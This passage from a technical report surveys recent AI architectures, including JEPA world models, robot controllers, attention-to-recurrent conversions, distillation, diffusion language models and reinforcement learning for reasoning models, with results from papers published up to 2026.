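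The researchers also trained H-JEPA on DROID, a collection of recordings of real robot arms in many different rooms. At first the encoder captured the room, which was easy to predict, but not the arm. They fixed this by also training the network to infer the movement between two successive encodings. Adding a second level then brought the planned path closer to the one a human operator had taken. But they never ran the plans on a robot, so this result has no success rate.

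H-JEPA partly answers the question LeCun left open in 2022. It learns several levels of abstraction from recordings that include the actions, but Zhang and colleagues leave learning from video without actions to future work. According to *WARP-JEPA* (2026), planning with H-JEPA takes a lot of computation, and a bad subgoal at a high level misdirects planning at the levels below. Wang, Bounou and colleagues note in *AdaJEPA* (2026) that developers usually freeze a world model after training, so planning can fail in conditions that the training did not cover. Continual learning is therefore a problem for world models as well as language models.

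### Robot controllers built on language models

Google DeepMind took the opposite approach with RT-2, which it presented in July 2023. It started with vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images. It divided each part of a robot's movement, such as the distance to the left or the turn of the wrist, into 256 steps and represented each step as a token. It trained the models to produce these tokens in response to a camera image and an instruction, while continuing to train them on web data.

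RT-2 therefore extended an existing system in the strict sense. In tests with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, it succeeded in 62% of trials, compared with 32% for RT-1, an earlier controller without web training. It could also use facts absent from the robot data. For example, when asked for something that could serve as a hammer, it picked up a rock. Web training let RT-2 apply the physical skills from its demonstrations to more objects and instructions, but did not teach it new kinds of movement.

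The company Physical Intelligence changed the design further with its 2024 model π0, which combines a vision-language model with a smaller network for movement. That network gradually turns random numbers into a series of up to 50 movements, a method called flow matching. This suits smooth motion better than RT-2's tokens. Its successor π0.5, from 2025, did chores such as clearing dishes in homes that were not in its training data. π*0.6, from later that year, also learned from the robot's own attempts and from human corrections.

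In 2026 some developers built robot controllers from video generators instead. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) calls such controllers world action models. One of them, DreamZero, predicts future video and the robot's actions together. Another, Fast-WAM, learns from video prediction but skips it while the robot is running to save time. The developers agree with LeCun that a robot controller should learn to predict the world, but they reject his advice to abandon generative models, and they start from pretrained weights.

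### Two approaches on one robot

Fu and colleagues designed LeWAM so that it can either plan or act directly. It has about 17 million weights, far fewer than a controller built on a language model. Its encoder feeds two branches, one that predicts the next encoding from an action and one that proposes actions by flow matching. To plan, LeWAM generates several action sequences, predicts where each will lead, adjusts them to get closer to the goal and chooses the best.

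In ten simulated tasks, LeWAM reached the goal 93.5% of the time on average, compared with 50.9% for LeWorldModel, an earlier JEPA that searches for actions without learned proposals. On four tasks with goals 100 steps away, the averages fell to 46.2% for LeWAM and 10.9% for LeWorldModel. LeWAM also planned about 32 times as fast. Another October paper, *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026), uses the name LeWAM for a different system, which its developers have not yet tried on real-world data.

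Fu and colleagues then tested LeWAM on a physical robot against π0.5 and Diffusion Policy, a method that learns each task from demonstrations without a language model. All the systems trained on the same demonstrations, but π0.5 had also been trained earlier. The table shows the number of successes in 30 trials of each task.

| System | Pick up and place a T-shaped block | Push the block into position | Stack rolls of tape | Average |
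|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 19 | 16 | 0 | 38.9% |
| LeWAM with a frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder | 15 | 12 | 5 | 35.6% |
| LeWAM trained from scratch | 16 | 8 | 6 | 33.3% |
| π0.5 | 14 | 3 | 9 | 28.9% |

LeWAM trained from scratch succeeded in four more trials out of 90 than π0.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its advantage in computation is clearer, since π0.5 needs about 13 times as many operations to produce a series of actions. Diffusion Policy, the narrowest of the three systems, had the best average but never stacked the tape, the task at which π0.5 did best.

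This is the closest available comparison between a JEPA and a controller built on a language model, but it does not test the main claims for either. On the physical robot, LeWAM chose actions directly from camera images without planning, which LeCun says agents should not do. π0.5 was not tested on varied instructions or in a new home. The earlier test of V-JEPA 2-AC did involve planning, but it used Octo for comparison, which was not built on a vision-language model.

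Comparing the two versions of LeWAM is also a small test of whether to keep trained parts. The version with an encoder already trained on video succeeded in 32 trials, and the version trained from scratch succeeded in 30. The pretrained encoder made little difference on these three narrow tasks with enough demonstrations, but it might help more with fewer demonstrations or more varied surroundings.

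### What AMI Labs has shown

LeCun told Meta in November 2025 that he was leaving and started AMI Labs to develop world models. IBM reports that the company raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment. AMI Labs' stated aims include building systems that have lasting memory, reason through many steps and do new tasks without training for them.

H-JEPA is the clearest evidence so far of AMI Labs' own research. French Tech Journal (2026), which tracks the company, reports that most earlier papers by its staff were tied to their previous employers. The H-JEPA paper lists AMI Labs alongside two universities and a French research institute. HWM came from Meta and several universities, and the LeWAM paper by Fu and colleagues does not list AMI Labs.

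AMI Labs has shown that planning at several levels can help a great deal in simulation and, on recorded robot data, brings plans closer to human movements. It has not shown H-JEPA controlling a physical robot, or one system that handles many kinds of task. The researchers trained H-JEPA separately for each environment, so each trained model is narrow. H-JEPA also takes its goals as pictures, and the researchers have not yet connected its higher levels to language.

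The approach could still succeed, since early versions of a better design can be narrow and weak, as the first convolutional networks were. But investors and researchers are judging AMI Labs mostly on its argument, because the company has no general system to examine. LeCun's own forecast is cautious. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that within five years, "at the very best", people might be convinced that they are on a good path to human-level intelligence.

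### Positions in between

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that scaling up existing systems would produce at least a key component of AGI and could produce all of it, but he suspected that one or two more breakthroughs would be needed. He has named continual learning and long-term planning among the gaps.

Hassabis's position is compatible with almost any of the outcomes discussed here. A breakthrough in memory might let builders keep a language model's weights. A breakthrough as large as the transformer might lead them to discard the weights and keep only the training data and some of the methods, as they did when transformers replaced recurrent networks. To predict whether language models will remain a component, he would have to say what kind of breakthrough he expects.

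Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, defended language models in a public debate with LeCun in late 2025. He argued that a simple objective can produce complicated abilities. Evolution selects only for reproduction, yet it produced human intelligence, and a network may likewise have to develop a lot of internal machinery to predict the next token well. This is a good answer to the claim that predicting words can teach a network only about words. It does not explain why the network needs so much more data than a child, and evolution, his own example, took a very long time.

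*From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) cites evidence for this kind of internal model. Researchers trained a transformer, OthelloGPT, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could then read the position of the pieces from its internal values with more than 99% accuracy. This shows that next-token prediction can produce a world model. But Othello has a small board and exact rules, so the result does not show that next-token prediction will produce a good model of a less predictable setting, such as a kitchen.

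Dubois goes further, claiming that language models are a restricted kind of world model. A world model has a set of states, a set of actions and a rule for what each action does to each state. For a language model, the state is the text so far, each action adds a token, and the rule is that the token goes at the end of the text. This fits the definition, but the rule is so trivial that a program typing random letters would fit equally well. A language model is useful because of how it chooses the next token, which the definition leaves out.

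Dubois's proposed path from language models to JEPA is more useful. Developers can train a network to predict several tokens at once, then a summary of the text to come, then its own next internal state, and finally the state of the world after an action. The earlier steps use ordinary text, of which there are about 10¹³ tokens, but Dubois estimates that there are only about 10⁹ examples with recorded actions for the last step. This shortage may be less serious than it looks, since 62 hours of robot recordings were enough for V-JEPA 2-AC after training on ordinary video. Dubois also suggests starting each step with the network trained in the previous one. If that worked, language models could be extended into world models, but he does not test it.

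A more conservative proposal keeps the language model as it is. Chang (2026) agrees with LeCun that language models only complete patterns, but considers them a necessary part of AGI. In *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, he proposes adding a layer that selects the relevant patterns, checks whether the reasoning supports the answer, records earlier conclusions and decides when to answer or refuse.

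In one demonstration, Chang gives a model two sums in which the minus sign means "plus", such as 7 − 4 = 11. Every leading model he tested then answered 11 to "8 − 3". This shows that a little context can override a strong habit, but GPT-3 could already follow a pattern from a few examples. The result is not evidence that a coordination layer would supply what the models lack. Chang's layer is a kind of harness with its own memory, and by itself it would not give the model new physical skills.

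Some researchers are combining the two approaches. In *ThinkJEPA*, a vision-language model processes a few widely spaced frames of a video and guides a JEPA that predicts the details. *LLM-JEPA* (Huang, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) applies JEPA-style training to language models, even though LeCun has told researchers who want human-level AI not to work on them. If such combinations succeed, it will be hard to say whether builders extended a language model or replaced it.

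### The AAAI survey

People who think that language models are a dead end often cite a survey from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's (AAAI) March 2025 report on the future of AI research. The survey had 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them academics. It asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, and 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

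Respondents judged whether scaling would be enough, not whether language models would be part of an AGI. LeCun and Chang could both answer "very unlikely", even though Chang thinks that AGI needs a language model. Hassabis might choose "unlikely" because he expects to need another breakthrough. The respondents were also not a random sample of AI researchers, and they answered before most of the systems in METR's table existed. The survey is therefore good evidence that many researchers doubted scaling alone in early 2025, but almost no evidence about how many expected to discard language models.

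## Passing a trained language model on to a successor, 2023 to 2026

Developers can replace a language model's design and still keep some of what the model learned. They can copy some of its weights into a different architecture, use it to teach a new model, or have it do part of the research that leads to one. Net2Net and OpenAI Five moved weights only between networks of nearly the same design, and Agarwal and colleagues wrote in 2022 that this method could not turn an ordinary network into a recurrent one. Since then, researchers have turned most of a transformer's attention layers into recurrent layers and kept much of what the model could do. This works because attention is closer to a recurrent calculation than it looks, and because further training restores much of the ability lost in the conversion.

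### Attention as a running sum

The main reason to attempt the change is to reduce memory use and computation. A transformer stores a key and a value for every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the text, and each new token takes more computation than the last. A recurrent layer has a state of fixed size.

Without the softmax, attention gives each token t the sum of (q_t · k_i)v_i over the tokens i up to that point. The network can then multiply in a different order. It can combine each value with its key as soon as the token arrives, add the result to a table S, and apply the query afterwards:

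S_t = S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ, with output S_t q_t

The earlier "river bank" example can be worked through this way. "River" had the value (10, 0) and the key (2, 0, 1, 1). "Bank" had the value (0, 10), the key (0, 2, 0, 1) and the query (1, 1, 2, 0).

1. After "river", the table's first row is (20, 0, 10, 10) and its second row is all zeros.
2. "Bank" adds nothing to the first row and changes the second to (0, 20, 0, 10).
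3. Multiplying each row by the query for "bank", number by number, and adding up gives (40, 20).

"River" therefore contributes twice as much as "bank", or 67% of the total, compared with 73% with the softmax. The table will still hold eight numbers after a million tokens, while ordinary attention would store six more numbers for each token.

The softmax rules out this shortcut because it takes the exponential of each score after the query and key have been combined. Removing the softmax also makes the layer worse at singling out one token. In this example, scores of 8 and 4 are weighted two to one in the running sum, but more than seven to one under the softmax.

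Another weakness is that a plain sum never forgets, so values with similar keys pile up. Many recent designs use a layer called Gated DeltaNet, which updates the table differently:

S_t = αS_(t−1)(I − βk_t k_tᵀ) + βv_t k_tᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, and the network calculates α and β, both between 0 and 1, for each token. α fades the whole table, much as a gate does in an LSTM, and β sets how much of the content stored under the current key to replace. If the key has length 1, α is 1 and β is 0.9, reading the table with that key gives 10% of the old content plus 90% of the new value, whereas the plain sum would give all of the old content plus all of the new value.

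The old query, key and value weights fit directly into such a layer, but a transformer has no weights for α and β. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taylor-Calibrate* that a converted model therefore often starts with poor settings, and much of its training goes toward correcting them. They estimate better starting values from how the original model's attention behaves.

### The Mamba in the Llama

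*The Mamba in the Llama* (Wang, Paliotta and colleagues, 2024), an influential early conversion, replaced attention layers in the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 with Mamba layers. Mamba is a recurrent layer with a much larger state than the simplest running sum. The old value weights supplied the layer's input, the key weights controlled what it wrote to its state, and the query weights controlled what it read out. Only the weights that determine how long information lasts were new.

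They kept the small networks between the attention layers and froze them during the first stage of training, assuming that these networks held most of the model's knowledge. They converted the attention layers gradually, starting with half, training the result, and then converting more. Training used 20 billion tokens and took less than five days on eight graphics processors.

The original model scored 8.00 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation that GPT-4 grades. With Mamba2, a later version of the layer, a model that kept half its attention layers scored 7.32, one that kept a quarter scored 6.74, one that kept an eighth scored 6.48, and one that kept none scored 5.64. Arithmetic scores fell more. The model with half its attention layers solved 59% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, and the one with a quarter solved 38%.

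The half-converted model beat the original on AlpacaEval, another conversation test. This is poor evidence that the new layers helped, because Wang and colleagues had also trained the half-converted model further on pairs of answers that AI models had ranked.

A separate comparison shows how much the old attention weights contributed. The researchers gave two half-converted models the same training, but started the new layers of one from the old attention weights and those of the other from random numbers. The first scored 48% on MMLU. The second scored 26%, about what guessing would give on a four-choice test, and could hardly hold a conversation. Training on 20 billion tokens or fewer could not easily make up for the lack of the old weights.

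The converted models also did better on average than a hybrid of similar size that NVIDIA had trained from scratch on 3.7 trillion tokens, although that comparison leaves out the training that had gone into Llama 3.

### Jet-Nemotron and cheaper conversions

A year later, in *Jet-Nemotron*, Gu, Hu and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA converted Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. They kept full attention in only two layers, limited attention to nearby tokens in two more, and used a new type of recurrent layer, based on Gated DeltaNet, in the rest.

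They chose the two layers by experiment. They gave every layer of the original model both an attention path and a recurrent one, and switched between the paths at random during training. They kept the weights of the small networks between the attention layers frozen. They then searched for the layers where attention mattered most. For finding facts in a text, attention mattered much in only two or three layers, and placing it in the chosen layers worked better than spacing the same number of attention layers evenly.

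With 64,000 tokens of text in memory, the original model could generate 241 tokens a second on one processor, and the converted model could generate 2,885. The converted model also scored higher on MMLU (60.8%, up from 59.5%) and on the harder MMLU-Pro (39.0%, up from 28.9%). But the conversion used 400 billion training tokens, 350 billion of them in a second stage that included extra text on mathematics and programming. After the first 50 billion, the best design scored only 58.1% on MMLU, so the conversion itself reduced accuracy slightly, and the later gains probably came from the extra data.

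It also had the hidden drawback of poor recall in very long texts, where a recurrent model should be most useful. In *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right*, Chen, Thai and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could find one item hidden in a long text. In the simplest version of the test, Jet-Nemotron found the item nearly every time in texts of 32,000 tokens, 56% of the time at 64,000 and never at 128,000.

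Chen and colleagues developed a method that needs much less training data, 2.3 billion tokens, or less than 0.01% of what the original models trained on. They kept attention in the quarter of the layers where losing it most damaged the recall of facts, and changed how the model marks positions. Their version of Qwen3-1.7B scored 55.9% on tests of common sense, compared with 58.5% for the original. It found hidden items less reliably than the original in texts of 32,000 tokens, but about twice as often in texts of 128,000.

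These tests left out long reasoning, where the same method did very badly. When other researchers gave a Qwen3-4B model converted with this method a set of mathematics tests, it averaged 6.4%, while the original averaged 58.5% when answering without a long chain of reasoning. Chen and colleagues had warned that conversion might weaken abilities that models acquire late in training, because their method used ordinary web text.

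### What a teacher passes on

All of these conversions used distillation. The original model, as teacher, gives a probability for every possible next token, and training adjusts the student's probabilities to match. This is more informative than a text alone, which contains only the token that came next. Suppose that the teacher gives "bank" 80% and "bed" 20% after "river", and the student gives each 50%. A common measure of the difference is

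Σ p log(p/q)

where p is the teacher's probability for each token and q the student's. It comes to 0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19, and falls to zero when the student agrees. A text in which "bank" came next would teach the student nothing about "bed".

A teacher model can also write the training text. Wang and colleagues had the original model answer a large set of prompts, then trained the converted model on those answers as well as the probabilities. Later versions still inherited their weights from a model of their own size but learned from a different teacher, the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1.

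Neither kind of training prepares the student for its own mistakes. During training it continues sensible text, but in use it has to continue its own output. An early error changes the recurrent state, which affects every later prediction, and the student can end up repeating itself or writing about something else. LeCun described this accumulation of errors, and here researchers could measure how much training reduced it.

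*On-Policy Attention Linearization* (Raje, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) added a stage for this purpose. The student generates an answer, and training moves its probabilities at every point in that answer towards the teacher's. The answers start at 512 tokens and double in length whenever progress stalls, up to 32,000. The researchers converted 27 of the 36 attention layers in Qwen3-4B and in MiMo-7B, a reasoning model from Xiaomi. Each conversion used about 3 billion tokens, of which the student generated 2 billion.

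| Test (% correct) | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after | MiMo-7B before | MiMo-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding items in texts of up to 32,000 tokens | 99.9 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 97.7 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 92.3 | 83.2 | 80.2 | 84.8 |
| Competition problems (MATH-500) | 96.4 | 92.0 | 97.0 | 93.8 |
| AIME 2024, a harder competition, one attempt | 73.8 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 65.4 |
| AIME 2024, at least one of eight attempts correct | 86.7 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
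| Average of all the mathematics results | 81.1 | 67.6 | 77.3 | 72.2 |

The students kept the ability to find information and most of their ability in mathematics, but lost more on the hardest problems. On AIME 2024 they mostly became less reliable, since with eight attempts they still solved nearly as many problems as before. On AIME 2025 even the score with eight attempts fell, from 80.0% to 63.3% for Qwen3-4B and from 83.3% to 73.3% for MiMo-7B. On tests of common sense they kept only 87% and 94% of the originals' performance. This may be because most of the reasoning prompts in the last stage were about mathematics, and distillation transfers only the abilities that the prompts exercise. The AIME figures are uncertain by several points. For 2025 the paper gives the converted Qwen model's score as 40.4% in one place and 35.0% in another.

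The added stage improved the results in a controlled comparison. The converted Qwen3-4B solved 33.3% of the AIME 2024 problems after 400 million tokens of it, compared with 17.5% after the same number of tokens of text written by the teacher and 17.1% after the same number from ordinary datasets. Raje and colleagues hope to use similar training for other design changes and so show that abilities "do not have to be tied to the architecture" in which a model first learned them. Their results support this for two small models and a recurrent layer chosen for its resemblance to attention.

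They used the original model as the teacher to recover lost abilities, not to add new ones. A student can outperform its teacher if it also learns from rewards, as Agarwal and colleagues' Atari agents did. But a student that only imitates cannot learn to do something its teacher never does. If language models cannot store new long-term memories, a successor will not learn to do so by copying their answers.

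### Hybrids in large open models

Companies with enough computing power usually train hybrids from scratch. Chen and colleagues write that converted hybrids typically perform worse than those trained from scratch, and that conversion is valuable mainly to groups that cannot afford full training. The large models below therefore mostly derive their design, but not their weights, from earlier transformers.

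The table gives the mix of layers in several models with public weights. Most entries come from *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that also counts a model as a hybrid if some of its attention layers are limited to part of the text.

| Model | Date | Layers that combine information from different tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-01 | January 2025 | Seven linear attention layers for each full one |
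| Gemma 3 (Google) | March 2025 | Five limited attention layers for each full one |
| Nemotron-H (NVIDIA) | April 2025 | Mostly Mamba-2, with a few full attention layers |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | April 2025 | Three limited attention layers for each full one |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | May 2025 | Full attention only |
| MiniMax-M1 | June 2025 | Seven linear attention layers for each full one |
| MiniMax-M2 | October 2025 | Full attention only |

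"Linear attention" here means a running sum or one of its refinements. NVIDIA reports in *Nemotron-H* (2025) that only about 8% of the model's layers are attention layers. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes Nemotron-H's successor, Nemotron 3 Super, as a model with 120 billion weights that also combines Mamba-2 with attention and a mixture of experts, and accepts up to a million tokens. Raje and colleagues list Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 among the open models that now use a hybrid design. Alibaba, which makes Qwen, thus moved from full attention to a hybrid within a generation of its models.

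MiniMax, a Chinese company, went in the opposite direction. After building two hybrids, it used full attention in all 62 layers of M2, a model with 229.9 billion weights. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* describes the model's individual parts as fairly conventional. MiniMax (2025) explained that, in a system for real customers, kinds of attention that need less computation were still some way from definitely beating full attention. The company also mentioned how complicated its software had become and how many different uses it had to serve.

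VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* gives a more specific reason. In MiniMax's tests, the methods that use less computation damaged multi-hop reasoning, which connects clues from different parts of a long text. For instance, page 3 of a file might name a ship's owner, and page 400 might give that owner's address. A model asked for the address of the ship's owner needs both pages. With full attention, it can look up either page after it receives the question, but with a running sum, it must already have stored both details in a table of fixed size.

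MiniMax had written that it was still working on attention that needs less compute, but many readers took its decision as proof that the approach had failed. Torsten Scholak, whose own team was building hybrids, pointed out in *Trouble in LA LA Land* (2025) that MiniMax had not said this. In May 2026 the company previewed M3, which uses sparse attention. A sparse layer calculates ordinary attention over only a selection of the earlier tokens, so it can avoid compressing the whole text into one table.

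M2 is therefore evidence against the methods MiniMax tested, at the quality the company needed in 2025. It is weaker evidence against hybrids in general, since NVIDIA and Alibaba judged the same trade-off differently. None of the three companies gave up attention altogether. Most of these hybrids keep the older mechanism in a minority of their layers because it does something that the running sum does not.

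### Diffusion language models

Other researchers have kept most of the transformer's architecture and changed how it generates text. A diffusion language model starts with text in which every token is hidden. It predicts all of them at once, keeps those it gives the highest probability, and repeats this until the text is complete. It can fill in the end of a sentence before the middle. Another version, called uniform diffusion, starts with random tokens, and the model can replace any of them at any step. "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" attributed some of GPT-4's poor planning to its inability to revise what it had written. The ability to replace tokens is therefore a plausible remedy, though a test would have to show that the model plans better.

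A trained next-token model can provide the starting weights for a diffusion model, but its outputs and its mask have to change. In the text "the river bank flooded", a next-token model predicts "bank" at the position of "river". A diffusion model has to predict it at the position of "bank" itself, so developers shift the old model's outputs by one place. *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) traces this method to DiffuGPT and DiffuLLaMA, early diffusion models that Gong and colleagues made from GPT-2 and Llama models. A next-token model also needs a mask that hides later tokens, and developers have to change it because a diffusion model uses the text on both sides of a gap.

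Making both changes abruptly would disturb the trained weights. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) describes a gradual conversion for models of up to 100 billion weights:

1. The developers divide the text into blocks. The model writes the blocks in order but fills in the tokens within each block by diffusion. Small blocks keep it close to its old way of working, and training gradually enlarges them until one block covers the whole text.
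2. They train it for a long period on whole texts.
3. They return to small blocks, which make the finished model faster to run.

The route can matter as well as the pace. *UNIFUSION* (2026) compared four routes from the same small GPT-2 model, with the same amount of training for each. It scored the resulting text by how predictable it was to another language model, with lower scores better. Going straight to uniform diffusion worked about as well as going through hidden tokens first. Going from uniform diffusion to hidden tokens gave a much worse score of 116. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and dull or repetitive text can also score well on this measure, so the experiment is better evidence that weights can survive the change than that the results are good.

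The method in *Don't Retrain, Align* also uses the old next-token model throughout training. It rewards the new diffusion model for keeping its internal values similar to the old one's, so the old model both supplies the weights and acts as a teacher. If diffusion turned out to be the better way to generate text, most of the money spent on next-token training would not have been wasted.

### Models as AI researchers

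A model's weights can be reused only in a successor whose design they roughly fit. But a language model can also help with the research for a successor of any design, since it can write the code for a system that has nothing in common with it. Even if the transformer can't be extended into general intelligence, it could still help build whatever replaces it.

The companies that build the leading models report that these models already do a large share of the work of AI development. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September it estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it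 had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's staff still set the research priorities.

Both companies made these measurements themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led the work. Counting code is more objective but measures research less well, because deciding that an experiment is worth running may take no code. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

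In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues report an independent test in which they gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and researchers may be overly critical of work on a question they have answered themselves. Still, the results suggest that good engineering was not enough to produce acceptable research.

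Some of the work of finding a new architecture is closer to engineering. The search in Jet-Nemotron compared positions for the attention layers, then several existing recurrent layers, then nine combinations of sizes for the best of those, Gated DeltaNet. Using the chosen sizes in the new layer raised the model's MMLU score from 56.3% to 58.1% at almost the same speed. People chose the candidates and designed the new layer, and an ordinary algorithm or a fixed set of trials, not a language model, carried out the search. NVIDIA automated more of the choice in *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), where a small trained network selected, from options people had defined, which parts of a model with 120 billion weights to keep in one with 74 billion.

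Gu and colleagues tested new layers inside the old, already trained model, which takes far less compute than training a network around each layer. They argue that a layer that fails this test is unlikely to succeed in full training. That is reasonable for layers that resemble attention, and agents could run many such comparisons. It is doubtful for a design that works on different principles, which might fail only because the inherited weights do not suit it. Somebody would still have to decide whether such a design deserved the compute for a trial from scratch, and the companies' figures do not measure that kind of judgement.

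## Reasoning added to language models, and the ARC tests, 2024 to 2026

Most developers have kept the transformer and tried to improve it by training its weights further. From 2024 they increasingly used reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The resulting "reasoning models" write out their working at length before they answer. OpenAI's o1 was the first to become widely known, in September 2024.

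That June, François Chollet had said that language models were leading the field away from AGI, and they did score close to zero on ARC, his set of puzzles. In November 2026 a successor to o1 scored 100% on the third version of the test. This is the best example so far of a broad system passing a limit that a well-informed critic had set for it. It is less clear how much of the system Chollet was describing remains in the successor.

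### Learning from answers that a program can check

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, with a detailed account of its training. The most informative part is an intermediate model, R1-Zero. DeepSeek took V3-Base, a language model that had completed only pre-training, and trained it on questions in subjects such as mathematics and programming. For each question, the training went like this:

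1. The model wrote several answers, each with its working.
2. A program scored the answers, for instance by comparing the final number with the known solution or by running code against tests. Suppose that there are four answers and they score 1, 0, 0 and 1.
3. The procedure turned each score into an "advantage" by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Both are 0.5 here, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1.
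4. It adjusted the weights to make every token in the answers with positive advantages more likely and every token in the others less likely, with a limit on how far one round could move the model.

If only one of the four answers had been right, its advantage would have been +1.73 and each wrong answer's would have been −0.58, so a rare success counts for more. If the four answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

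Training on many problems is practical because nobody has to write out worked solutions. But the program scores only the result, so it marks a sound derivation wrong if there is a slip in the last line and marks a lucky guess right.

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, and its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. DeepSeek had kept V3-Base's architecture and started from its weights, so this was extension in the strict sense. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek's staff edited them before using them as training material for R1. They started the final R1 model from V3-Base's weights rather than R1-Zero's.

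### Whether this training adds ability

The method works only if the model already gets some answers right. A model with a 5% chance of answering a question correctly on each try has a 56% chance of getting at least one right answer in 16 tries. If its chance on each try is 0.1%, that falls to 1.6%, so it almost never has a success to learn from. Some researchers therefore suspect that the training adds no ability, and only makes a model reliably produce answers that it could already produce occasionally after pre-training.

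The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in 64 independent tries is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. A model can therefore score very poorly with one attempt per problem but very well with many.

For example, a model might have a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems before training, so it would score 5% with one attempt per problem and about 96% with 64. After training, it might always solve 70 of them and never solve the other 30, so it would score 70% however many attempts it had. It would be far more useful, but it would have lost the ability to solve 30 problems that it could sometimes solve before.

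Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The tests covered mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the originals caught up and usually overtook them as attempts increased. On one mathematics test, an original 32-billion-weight model scored about nine points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The trained models solved very few problems that the originals never did. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, widened the range of problems a model could solve.

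One objection is that a model given many attempts can reach the right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues had already checked for this by reading the working on some of the hardest problems, and found that the original models usually had at least one valid solution. They also saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess hardly ever passes the tests. But when Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an AIME attempt only if its reasoning was sound as well, the trained model led at every number of attempts. They used another language model to judge the reasoning, so their result depends on how accurate its judgments were.

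In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA offered a different kind of reply, arguing that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few kinds of problem. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles. The original model failed some of the puzzles no matter how many attempts it had, while the trained one solved them nearly every time. The gains were largest where the original had been weakest. On some mathematics problems, where it was already strong, pass@k at high k hardly rose or even fell, as Yue and colleagues would expect. The starting model had also learned from R1's answers, so the experiment did not test pre-training alone.

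Two further experiments from 2025 help explain why the results conflict. Shao and colleagues rewarded a Qwen mathematics model at random, and its score on a standard test still rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so most of that gain must have come from drawing out what the model had already learned. Random rewards did little for models from other families, which suggests that Qwen's pre-training was unusual. Yuan and colleagues taught a model a set of invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. The model could then solve problems that combined more than two, which it could not do before. Ordinary training on worked examples of the same problems did not have this effect.

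Reinforcement learning can thus teach a model to combine skills it has, given problems of the right difficulty, but it can also only strengthen the model's existing habits. This distinction becomes less useful as tasks get longer. Suppose a proof takes 200 decisions and the original model gets each one right 90% of the time. Its chance of completing the proof is about one in 1.4 billion. If training raises the figure to 99.9% for each decision, the chance becomes 82%. The original model could make every decision correctly, but in practice nobody could have obtained the proof from it through repeated attempts.

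OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that its reasoning model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics, such as the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about covering a network with loops. It seems unlikely that pre-training had already left these solutions in the model for reinforcement learning to bring out. But outsiders cannot sample GPT-5.6 Sol as it was before reinforcement learning, so they cannot run the comparison that Yue and colleagues made.

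### Chollet's claim of 2024

An ARC puzzle requires the solver to infer an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. For instance, three example pairs might each show a green outline on a black background, with the inside of the outline turned yellow in the output. If the test grid contains two outlines, one of which has a small gap, a solver who has understood the rule colours only the closed one. An answer with even one wrong square scores nothing.

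In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024, Chollet described language models as an off-ramp on the way to AGI. He thought OpenAI had delayed AGI by five to ten years, because its success had ended open publication of leading research and drawn money and attention away from other ideas. He argued that a language model stores an enormous number of patterns and retrieves one that fits the problem. If none fits, the model has to put together a new procedure on the spot, and he thought larger models would be no better at this. He recommended combining neural networks with a search through possible programs.

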